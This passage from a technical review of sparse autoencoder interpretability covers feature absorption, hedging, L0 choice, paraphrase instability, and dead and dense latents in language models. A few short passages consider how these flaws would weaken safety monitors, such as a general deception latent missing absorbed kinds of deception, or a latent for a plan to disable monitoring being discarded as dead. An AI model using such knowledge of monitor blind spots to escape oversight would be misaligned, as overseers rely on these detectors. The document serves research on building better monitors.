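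A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more detailed measurements from a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92% of activations in these blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternatives were random text.

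*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment science blog in November, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute one concept in some contexts and a different one in others.

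The earlier evidence on transcoders also favors neurons. In the case Shabalin and Piotrowski measured, nearly all of the match with the layer's mechanism came from latents that copied a neuron.

However, a model may need a very large number of neurons at once. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model and leave out a block of neurons that processes every token. Including that block raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under Goodfire's rule from 8% to about 18%. In a test of 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but usually a larger number. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 38% to 22%, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to 286,000.

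Those counts mean that a full account of one token could be very long, but they don't show that individual neurons lack clear meanings, and inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% figure. An account of a narrower behavior can be shorter, as researchers at the nonprofit Transluce showed in 2025 with neuron circuits that were both sparse and faithful. Still, a single neuron may be only a small part of a variable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts.

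Labels remain uncertain too. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how far the audit looks into weak activations and on what counts as one job. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their 95% accuracy comes from an easy comparison with random text, which rarely contains near misses like "coffin", a word the "coffee" latent also responded to.

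## Feature absorption and other missed detections

A latent can fail to activate on an input even though its feature is present and the model uses that feature. The best-studied cause is feature absorption, in which a more specific latent carries the general feature's direction along with its own, so the general latent doesn't activate. Absorption leaves the general latent with exceptions that look arbitrary, whereas in harmless feature splitting people can easily state what each of the resulting latents covers. Chanin and colleagues, who named the problem, warn that it makes latents unreliable for tracking behaviors such as deception.

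### Why the sparsity penalty favors absorption

Absorption arises when features form a hierarchy, in which a child feature is present only when its parent is. For example, every token for the word "short" starts with S. Suppose the parent is on for 25% of inputs and the child for 5%, and their directions p and c are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation is then p on 20% of inputs, p + c on 5%, and zero on the rest.

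The obvious dictionary has one latent for each feature, and both latents fire when both features are on. In an absorbing dictionary, the child's latent has the decoder direction p + c and the parent's latent has the encoder direction p − c, where p and c are the unit directions of the parent and child features. When both features are on, the parent's latent computes (p − c)·(p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0 and stays off.

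| Activation | Share of inputs | Obvious dictionary: parent, child | Absorbing dictionary: parent, child |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| p + c | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0 | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average L0 | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the absorbing one is sparser, so training favors it. The parent's latent now fires on only 20 of every 25 inputs that contain its feature, a recall of 80%. Its precision is still 100% and its decoder direction is still p, so neither its strongest examples nor its direction would reveal the inputs it misses.

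Chanin and colleagues prove that training can reach this solution gradually. They give the parent's latent the encoder direction p − δc and the child's latent the decoder direction c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and in this example the average L1 penalty is 0.30 − 0.05δ, so each small increase in δ lowers the loss. In the proof, the child's decoder direction can grow longer than 1. If training holds its length at 1, the child latent's value has to rise to √2 at full absorption, but the penalty is then 0.27, still below the 0.30 without absorption.

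TopK SAEs have the same incentive to absorb features, even though they have no sparsity penalty. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that absorption frees one of the k places, which the SAE can use to reconstruct something else.

Chanin and colleagues also trained an SAE with four latents on four artificial features. One feature was active 25% of the time and the other three 5% of the time. The SAE recovered all four features when they were independent. When one of the rarer features appeared only with the common one, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

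Partial absorption, a weaker form, doesn't need a strict hierarchy. When 95% of the child feature's appearances were with the parent feature, the parent's latent still fired on the pair, but at 0.67 instead of 1.00. Partial absorption also occurred when the parent's strength varied. In one set of examples, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 when the parent was at normal strength and didn't fire when the parent was a quarter weaker.

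### A latent for "starts with S" that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by giving Gemma 2 2B a few examples and then asking it for the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word's own token, then found the latents in Gemma Scope SAEs that best matched each probe. No SAE was as accurate as the probes.

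One latent in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the "S" probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent that responds to variants of "short" fired instead. The cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the "S" probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "S" direction to the activation.

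Ablation showed that the model relied on this contribution. Chanin and colleagues measured how far the correct letter's logit was above the average for the wrong letters. Ablating the "short" latent reduced this lead by more than 6, while ablating any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. Ablating what remained of the "short" latent after removing the probe's direction had no significant effect. The probe's direction has a similarity of 0.12 to the latent's decoder direction and makes up only about 1.4% of its squared length, but it accounts for nearly all of the latent's effect on spelling.

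This is good evidence that the model uses the first letter of "short" while the latent that seems to represent it is off. Ablating the main latent would miss this, as with the lowercase "L" latent on "London". In a separate experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by turning off the latent for the true letter and turning on the latent for another letter. The edit worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, but so could other problems.

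### Measuring the absorption rate

To measure absorption across many tokens, Chanin and colleagues first find the main latent for a letter, or several if the feature has split. They then collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. For each of these tokens, they estimate the effect of ablating every other latent. A token counts as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect meets two conditions:

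- Its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025.
- Its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent.

The absorption rate is then

absorption rate = number of absorptions / number of the letter's tokens that the probe detects

For example, if the probe correctly detects 500 tokens that start with S, the main latents miss 100 of them, and 60 of those misses meet both conditions, the rate is 60/500 = 12%. The other 40 misses either have a different cause or involve absorption that the test can't identify.

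Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and some they trained for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs and varied widely between letters, but it had no clear pattern across layers. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) report an absorption rate of 49% for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

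A less sparse SAE misses fewer cases but produces more false positives. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0.

The metric probably underestimates absorption, because it doesn't count cases in which the main latent still fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has copied the letter to the final token, so ablating a latent at the word itself has little effect.

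SAEBench avoids the layer limit by measuring how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes. This makes the results more consistent across layers, according to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025). But it drops the ablation step, which provided evidence that the model uses the contribution.

### Absorption in semantic concepts

First letters are a convenient test because every token has a definite right answer. Spelling is a surface property, and a safety monitor would need to detect meanings, but the derivation applies to any hierarchy. Researchers have also found similar gaps in semantic concepts.

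Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured absorption in natural text for ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, colors and animals. They estimated the share of each family's representation that came from latents other than the main ones. In GPT-2, the average share ranged from 46% to 55% across three ordinary SAE designs. For the BatchTopK SAE, it was 55% on these families but 25% on first letters. Some of the difference may be ordinary splitting, since an SAE with a latent for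 each country may have no latent for countries in general. Even so, the results give no reason to think that absorption is limited to spelling.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also study semantic families, but they use "absorption" for a different error, in which one parent latent replaces the latents for its children. In their model, each child's direction is v + αrᵢ, where v is the shared parent direction and rᵢ is specific to the child. If k children are active, separate latents reconstruct them perfectly at a sparsity cost of λk. A single latent for v costs only λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. The single latent is therefore cheaper when

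λ > α²k / (k − 1)

If only one child is active, as is usual for token identity, the single latent is never the better solution. The SAE keeps a separate latent for each child, and each one includes v, which is absorption in the original sense. If several children are active, a strong enough penalty could instead remove the specific latents.

Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on semantic families in a small Pythia model. In families not used to design the test, SAE directions leaned more toward the parent where the formula predicted they would, with partial correlations of magnitude 0.61 and 0.91 at two layers. This shows that semantic hierarchies affect decoder directions, but it doesn't show how often latents fail to fire.

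None of these families involves safety. A general latent for deception would be at risk of absorption if the model has a general deception feature and the dictionary also has latents for specific kinds of deception. Absorption would make the general latent miss the kinds common enough to have their own latents. If eight such kinds each made up 10% of all deception, full absorption would reduce the general latent's recall to 20%. Measuring this would require reliable labels for deception, which are much harder to get than labels for first letters.

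### Feature hedging in small dictionaries

Absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries, but using a smaller one introduces a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes. When an SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, it mixes some of one into the latent for the other.

Suppose the SAE in the earlier example has room for only one latent. A latent for p alone leaves an average squared error of 0.050, because it always misses c. The best single direction is about p + 0.24c, which reduces the error to 0.038. An SAE trained on data with these frequencies learned nearly the same mixture, with about a quarter as much c as p.

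| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Gets worse when the dictionary is | Larger | Smaller |
| Relationship between the features | Hierarchy | Any correlation |
| Effect on the latent | The encoder has exceptions | Encoder and decoder both mix features |

If two features rarely occur together, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other, so it may respond too weakly when both are present. In the toy experiments, a stronger L1 penalty prevented hedging between weakly correlated features, but not between features in a hierarchy or features that rarely occurred together.

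To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should shift along those of the new latents as the new latents take over features from them. The shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it persisted with 65,536. In one case, a new latent for style sheets had the largest effect on an old latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly to link style sheets.

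### Setting L0 too low

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents can fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created data with 50 correlated features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, yet the SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. Comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore have favored the wrong dictionary.

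Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, small changes away from the true dictionary can reduce the error, so training would leave the correct solution even if it started there. For example, a latent for French poetry might include a negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature because the two rarely appear together. An L0 that was too high also mixed features, but many latents remained correct. SAEs that began training with a high L0 recovered when it fell to the right value, while those that began with one too low did not fully recover.

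The right L0 for an SAE trained on a language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average similarity between decoder directions, which rises when latents contain parts of the same features. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing also worked best at an L0 of about 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The similarity can stay near its minimum over a wide range of L0, so it is better for ruling out very low values than for finding the best one.

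There may also be no single right L0. In the first-letter study, individual latents were most accurate at an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50–100 in the second half, and the best L0 differed between letters. Those scores came from single latents in different SAEs, so they don't directly contradict the figure of 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that one L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

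### Latents that drop out under paraphrase

A higher L0 can make rare latents less stable, at least in TopK SAEs. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (September 2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues measured how often a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. In GPT-2, they separately varied the dictionary size and k, the number of latents allowed to fire. They classed a latent as rare if it was active on 0.5–5% of a sample.

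| k | Rare latents still active after paraphrase |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% |
| 64 | 59.1% |
| 128 | 49.7% |

Dictionary size made little difference. When dictionary size and k increased together, from 3,072 latents with k = 32 to 12,288 with k = 128, the rate for rare latents fell from 65.0% to 58.5%, while the rate for common latents stayed above 95%. Reconstruction improved as k increased, so measuring reconstruction alone would not have revealed the drop.

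Latents seem to stop firing under paraphrase because of competition near the TopK cutoff, where a small change in wording can push a latent out even if its value hardly changes. In one example, a rare latent ranked 128th, only 0.022 above the cutoff. After a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content, it fell to 155th and no longer fired. Among the activations closest to the cutoff, 94.1% disappeared under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

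Some of these losses may be harmless, since a latent that tracks particular wording should stop firing when the wording changes. A larger k also includes weaker activations, which may lower the average even if strong ones are just as stable. The test also averages the activations over a whole text before encoding them, whereas SAEs normally encode each token's activations separately.

Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by training on pairs of paraphrases, with a penalty when a latent active on the first text does not rank clearly above the strongest excluded latents on the second. On new texts, the rate for rare latents rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss of reconstruction. But the rate rose by only 1.7 percentage points in a Qwen model and fell by 0.8 points in Gemma 2 9B.

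### Matryoshka SAEs and orthogonality penalties

Matryoshka SAEs counter absorption because their loss includes the reconstruction error of each nested dictionary separately. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains a latent for female words, and only a larger one contains a latent for "Lily". If the female-words latent did not activate on "Lily", the smallest dictionary would reconstruct that word's activation poorly, and the loss would rise.

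In Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 5% for the Matryoshka SAE and 49% for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less variance (70% versus 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Its advantage may depend on the setting. Dalili and Mahdavi, using a later version of the metric on GPT-2 at an L0 of 120, found that BatchTopK had the lowest first-letter absorption of the ordinary designs, lower than Matryoshka's.

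Matryoshka SAEs also increase hedging because their inner dictionaries are small. Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts it, so *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the smaller dictionaries less weight to make the two errors partly cancel. Giving each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved sparse probing while keeping absorption low. However, the best weight can differ between features, so one setting can't remove both errors for all of them.

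An orthogonality penalty instead discourages similar decoder directions. In the first example, absorption gives the parent's direction p and the child's direction p + c a cosine similarity of 0.71, so the penalty would push them apart. Jin and colleagues object that the penalty acts on the decoder, while the missed detections come from the encoder. The penalty could also separate features whose directions are similar in the model itself.

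Their own method, C²R, finds pairs of latents with similar decoder directions and penalizes dividing a feature between them across a batch of inputs. They report less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction. Their proof that the penalty discourages absorption applies only once the child's latent has taken over enough of the parent's value. In their trained SAEs, 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs met this condition. With typical values from those SAEs, the threshold is roughly a tenth of the parent's value, so the proof does not cover smaller amounts of absorption.

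### Subspaces and groups of latents

Dalili and Mahdavi's June 2026 paper replaces single directions with small subspaces. For GPT-2, their dictionary has 4,096 groups of six directions each, and the 20 that respond most strongly are active on each token. A group can represent both a general concept, such as weekdays, and the specific day, so the day doesn't need a separate latent that might absorb the general one.

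| Measure | Best ordinary design | Subspace dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| First letters, share of cases fully absorbed | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Ten concept families, average absorption | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Identifying the member of a family | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Loss recovered | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Accuracy of labels | 88.4% | 83.2% |

In Mistral-7B, full absorption of first letters fell from 17.0% to 4.4%, though the comparison was with an existing SAE, not one trained under matched conditions. The share of loss not recovered is about four times as large, even though the drop in loss recovered looks small. Labels are also less accurate, perhaps because one group can cover several related concepts. For example, one group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons.

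The result for concept families partly reflects how the test counts latents. The test scores a group of six directions as one unit but scores ordinary latents one at a time. With groups of two, average absorption was 43.4%, close to that of the best ordinary design. The first-letter comparison is fairer because it scores every direction separately.

Researchers can also read several latents of an existing SAE together, as they can with a split feature. In the first example, reading the parent's and child's latents together raises recall from 80% to 100%. But the right latents are hard to find. Chanin and colleagues report that most absorbing latents have a similarity of only 0.05–0.15 with the probe, and a general concept may have many such latents.

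Another option is to sum every active latent's contribution to the concept's direction. On "short", this would include the contribution that the main latent misses. But the sum equals, up to a constant, the output of a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, so it requires the labeled data that a ready-made latent was supposed to make unnecessary.

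## Dead latents and dense latents

A dead latent doesn't fire on any input in a large sample, and a dense latent fires on a large share of all tokens. Both are sometimes failures of training, and researchers have often treated them that way, but how often a latent fires doesn't show whether the model uses what the latent represents.

### How a latent dies

A latent learns only from tokens on which it fires. When the ReLU or TopK step sets its value to zero, the latent adds nothing to the reconstruction, and a small change to its weights would not alter this. The loss therefore gives those weights no gradient, so they stop changing.

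*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes two ways a latent can die. Its value before the ReLU may be negative on every input, or it may sometimes be positive but never among the k largest. A latent that is always negative recovers only if the SAE changes the offset it subtracts from every activation, which can be very slow. A latent that is positive but outranked can recover if the values of the latents above it fall during training.

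Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were dead in a 2-million-latent SAE for GPT-2. They also cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Dead latents waste computation and leave fewer latents to reconstruct the model's activations.

### Reviving dead latents

One remedy for dead latents is resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used. At intervals during training, they gave these latents new weights that pointed toward activations the SAE reconstructed badly.

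Gao and colleagues relied mainly on two other changes. They started each latent with its encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so that it would respond to activations containing the direction it adds. They also added an auxiliary loss, AuxK, that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error term e:

main loss + α‖e − ê‖²

Here ê is the reconstruction from the dead latents with the largest values (typically 512 of them), and α is typically 1/32. In the worked example near the start, the error term was (0.20, 0.10, 0.20). A dead latent with the direction (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and a value of 0.3 would reproduce this error exactly, so the auxiliary loss provides a gradient toward that solution. With both changes, only 7% of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4.

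*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports rates with and without the auxiliary loss for 9,216-latent SAEs trained on Gemini text embeddings. Simon and colleagues did the same for ESM3, a protein model, and also tried subtracting the average activation before encoding.

| SAE | Remedy | Dead without it | Dead with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini embeddings, k = 64 | Auxiliary loss | 29.4% | 0.4% |
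| Gemini embeddings, k = 128 | Auxiliary loss | 14.1% | 2.0% |
| ESM3 | Auxiliary loss | About 75% | About 25% |
| ESM3 | Subtracting the average | About 75% | Near 0% |

The auxiliary loss does less for ESM3 because some numbers in that model's activations are large and nearly constant. Suppose one number is about 1,000 on every input while the others vary by about 1. A latent with an encoder weight of −0.01 on that number has about 10 subtracted from its pre-activation every time, so it never fires. A latent with a weight of +0.01 has about 10 added, so it fires on every input. The large constant therefore produces both dead latents and extremely dense ones. The auxiliary loss can't revive a latent whose pre-activation is always negative, because that loss also applies a ReLU first.

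Simon and colleagues measure the problem with γ, the length of the average activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Before training, the chance that a latent is negative on all of 100,000 inputs is about

Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 0.001% at γ = 1 and 30% at γ = 8, roughly the value for the ESM3 layer in the table. It approaches 50% as γ grows, because half of all random directions point away from the average. TopK competition leaves further latents dead. The problem was worst in protein and vision models, and for every language model they tested, Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead latents.

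### What a revived latent learns

Reviving a latent does not make it faithful. The auxiliary loss trains it to reconstruct whatever the other latents miss, whether or not the model uses that part of the activation. Suppose the dictionary for the invented model, whose output depends only on u, already has a latent for u. The reconstruction error then consists mostly of v, so a revived latent would learn v, which has no effect on the model's output.

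Revived latents can still be informative. In ESM3, subtracting the average raised the number of known biological concepts that at least one latent tracked well from 73 of 187 to 127. This is good evidence that the latents predict these concepts, but the comparison did not test whether ESM3 uses the latents' directions.

Resetting latents doesn't always improve prediction. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave some of an SAE's latents new random weights before training it further on chat data, because they suspected that the existing latents were "already taken" and could not adapt to chat. The reset did not clearly improve detection of harmful requests, and it lowered the interpretability scores.

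### Dead or merely rare

A latent that seems dead may just be waiting for the right text. If it fires on average once per million tokens, independently each time, the chance that it stays silent on a million tokens is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 37%

A latent that fires on average once per million tokens has about a 0.005% chance of staying silent on 10 million tokens, but one that fires once per 10 million tokens has a 37% chance. More generally, if a latent stays silent on N tokens, we can rule out firing rates above about 3/N with 95% confidence.

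Real text makes the estimate worse because related tokens occur together. If the latent fires on one run of ten consecutive tokens in every 10 million, its average rate is still one in a million. But the chance that it never fires in a million-token sample is now about 90%.

In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), some SAEs with a low L0 trained on synthetic data had many latents that counted as dead despite an auxiliary loss. These latents did fire occasionally, but too rarely for the window used to identify dead latents. The paper suggests that training had settled into a poor solution, so firing rarely isn't evidence that a latent represents a valuable concept.

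The distinction matters for a rare, dangerous concept, such as a plan to disable monitoring. During training, Gao and colleagues flag a latent as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens. A latent for a rarer concept could therefore receive auxiliary updates that pull it toward unrelated errors, and resampling could overwrite it. Even if it survived training, an analyst might delete it along with the dead latents. The dictionary may also never learn the concept.

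Collecting text that contains the concept is a more efficient check than taking a larger sample of ordinary text. If the concept appears once per million tokens in ordinary text and once per 1,000 in the collected text, then 10 million ordinary tokens and 10,000 collected tokens would each contain it about 10 times. The collected text must make the model represent the dangerous plan itself, and an article about such plans might not do that.

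Researchers can also train a dictionary on such text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 models on 195,000 medical questions and answers. Restricting the data to one domain left more latents for medical features, and these SAEs explained up to 20% more variance than SAEs trained on broader data. The same approach might leave latents for a dangerous concept, but only if researchers know what text to collect.

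### The case that dense latents are artifacts

Researchers commonly call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Penalizing L0 does little to prevent dense latents, because L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies. For example, L0 is 1 if 100 latents each fire on 1% of tokens, or if two latents each fire on half of all tokens and the rest never fire.

Gao and colleagues found that SAEs can use this freedom when k is large. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so an SAE with k = 512 can reconstruct them well by using the directions with the most variance on nearly every token, much like principal component analysis, which finds those directions. Such solutions began to appear at k = 256 and were clear at k = 512. Their latents were noticeably harder to interpret, and ablating one affected a broader range of output tokens.

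Dense latents also tend to get poor labels at lower values of k. Smith and colleagues found that interpretability fell as firing frequency rose at every sparsity level they tested. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that almost none of the frequently firing latents examined in a protein-structure model were clearly interpretable. But a variable that people find hard to name can still be important to the model's computation.

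Even the GPT-2 results are mixed. The two densest latents recurred in SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained in different ways. Both tracked position, one firing more later in the text and the other more near the beginning. Another recurring latent responded most strongly to repetitive sequences. Gao and colleagues also found latents with nearly opposite decoder directions, which they suspected were a sign of failed optimization.

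### Retraining without the dense directions

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the result. As a control, they did the same with the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

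The SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original or the control. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't remove dense latents, as their number stabilized early.

This is good evidence that something in the activations gives rise to dense latents, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. A high-variance direction that had no effect on later layers would pass the same test, because once it was removed, representing it would no longer reduce an SAE's reconstruction error. The control matched the number of latents but probably not the variance they explained, so the test can't separate the effect of density from that of variance.

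Individual dense latents are also less reliable than the subspace they span. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, found that SAEs trained with different random seeds recovered the same dense subspace but different latents within it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their latents may span the model's dense variables without aligning with them individually, and that some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features.

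### Why dense latents come in opposed pairs

Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens had a near-opposite partner. Sun and colleagues measured this by multiplying the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder directions by that of their decoder directions, so a pair with both similarities at −0.95 scores 0.90. Most of these latents scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in both GPT-2 and Gemma.

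*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that such pairs can be the best solution to the training objective. Suppose a variable is 0 on 30% of tokens, 1 on 40% and 2 on 30%. With an offset of 0, one latent can represent it with an average L1 penalty of 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.0. With an offset of 1, the SAE needs two opposite latents, one for values above 1 and one for values below, but the average penalty falls to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

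The L1 penalty is lowest when the offset is the variable's median. If a variable is at its minimum on more than half of all tokens, the median is that minimum and one latent is enough. Otherwise the SAE generally needs two, and neither fires on more than half of the tokens. Dorrell's proof covers a single variable, an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder, so it doesn't fully account for the JumpReLU and TopK SAEs that Sun and colleagues studied. But it makes failed optimization a less likely explanation for the pairs.

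The pairing then comes from the rule that latents can't be negative, even if the underlying direction is real. Dorrell notes that the pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative values. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, built signed latents and found that one could steer a model both ways along its direction, while a pair of nearly opposite ordinary latents could not.

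Their dictionaries also had a lower share of dead latents, by 35–82 percentage points at an L0 of 64. Part of that gap may be because the signed dictionaries were also half as wide and used resets for dead latents.

The two sides of a direction need not have opposite meanings. In a blinded audit, Wieciech and colleagues could rarely name an opposition between the two sides of a signed latent. Opposed directions can also belong to two separate features, as in the toy model Bal studied. Researchers therefore can't infer the meaning of one latent in an opposed pair from the label of the other.

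### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six kinds, and tested only two of those kinds by editing the model's activations.

| Kind | What it follows | Where it mostly appears | Edit tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Early layers; distance from the start of the text, throughout | None |
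| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs between texts | Middle layers | Steering |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Last layers | Ablation |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Final layer | None |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Early layers | None |
| Principal component | The direction with the most variance | Various layers | None |

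Only one pair of opposed latents per layer closely matched the top principal component, so at ordinary sparsity most dense latents are not simply copies of the highest-variance directions.

The context-binding latents have no fixed label. In one text, one pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered toward each latent of a pair and had a judge model compare the continuations with passages where the two latents had fired. For the 11 most successful pairs, the judge was unsure in 2–5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts.

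Steering the latent thus brought up the topic it had followed in that text. This supports the editing claim, but the latents might instead represent a general property that nobody has managed to describe. A monitor that gave such a latent a fixed label would probably be wrong on the next document.

The ablation results come closer to showing that the model uses these latents. Before predicting a token, Gemma divides its final activation by the activation's length. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and only the first number affects the logits directly. Dividing by the length, 5, turns the first number into 0.6. If the second number is set to zero, the length is 3 and the first number becomes 1, so the model's prediction is more confident.

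One nullspace pair seems to work this way. When Sun and colleagues ablated it, the entropy of the output, a measure of the model's uncertainty, fell, but it fell much less when they held the rescaling factor fixed. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, so belonging to this group doesn't show what a latent does.

Some dense latents reflect real structure, and a few have measured effects, but more than half remain unexplained. The title's claim that dense latents are "features, not bugs" is therefore too broad.

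### What frequency penalties discard

Smith and colleagues tried to remove dense latents by changing the sparsity penalty. If latent i fires with frequency fᵢ, their penalty is proportional to

Σ fᵢ(1 + fᵢ/f₀)

The first part is the usual L0 penalty, and the second grows with the square of the frequency. The setting f₀ determines the frequency above which the second part is larger.

With f₀ = 0.1, one latent that fires on 40% of tokens adds 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 to the penalty. Eight latents that each fire on a separate 5% of tokens add a total of 8 × 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.6, although both arrangements add 0.4 to L0. The penalty therefore favors splitting a dense latent into several rarer ones, even if the model uses the original as a single variable.

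On Gemma 2 9B, the penalty eliminated most dense latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. The researchers also weighted interpretability scores by firing frequency. The weighting matters when a dictionary has, for example, 99 clear latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens and one opaque latent that fires on 50%. The clear latents make up 99% of the dictionary but only 17% of all firings. The new SAEs tended to beat standard JumpReLU SAEs on the weighted score.

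Smith and colleagues doubted that this was a real improvement, because the penalty might simply split an opaque dense latent into several equally opaque ones. In the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a reader objected that dense latents might form the axes of a real subspace, in which case splitting them would move the dictionary further from the model. One of the researchers replied that something like this was plausible. Sun and colleagues also argue against using a penalty to remove dense latents. Nobody in this exchange had compared the effects of editing the latents before and after the split, which would settle the question.

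### Tests that do not depend on frequency

How often a latent fires does not by itself determine whether it is faithful. The invented model would use u and not v whether each was active on 40% of tokens or one in a million.

For a dense latent, researchers should look for an opposite latent and edit the two together as one coordinate. They can replace its value on each token with its value from another token, as Braun and colleagues did for one high-variance direction, and check whether the output changes more or less than when they make the same edit to other directions with similar variance. Repeating the edit with the rescaling factor held fixed would show whether an effect depends only on the activation's length. A subspace that is stable across seeds is a better target than any one latent in it, as with variables that fill a plane.

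To test a silent latent, researchers first need inputs that contain its supposed concept. If the latent fires on them, researchers can ablate it on the tokens where it fires and compare the result with ablating other latents of similar strength. They should report the effect on those tokens rather than an average over ordinary text.

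## How dictionary features perform as detectors

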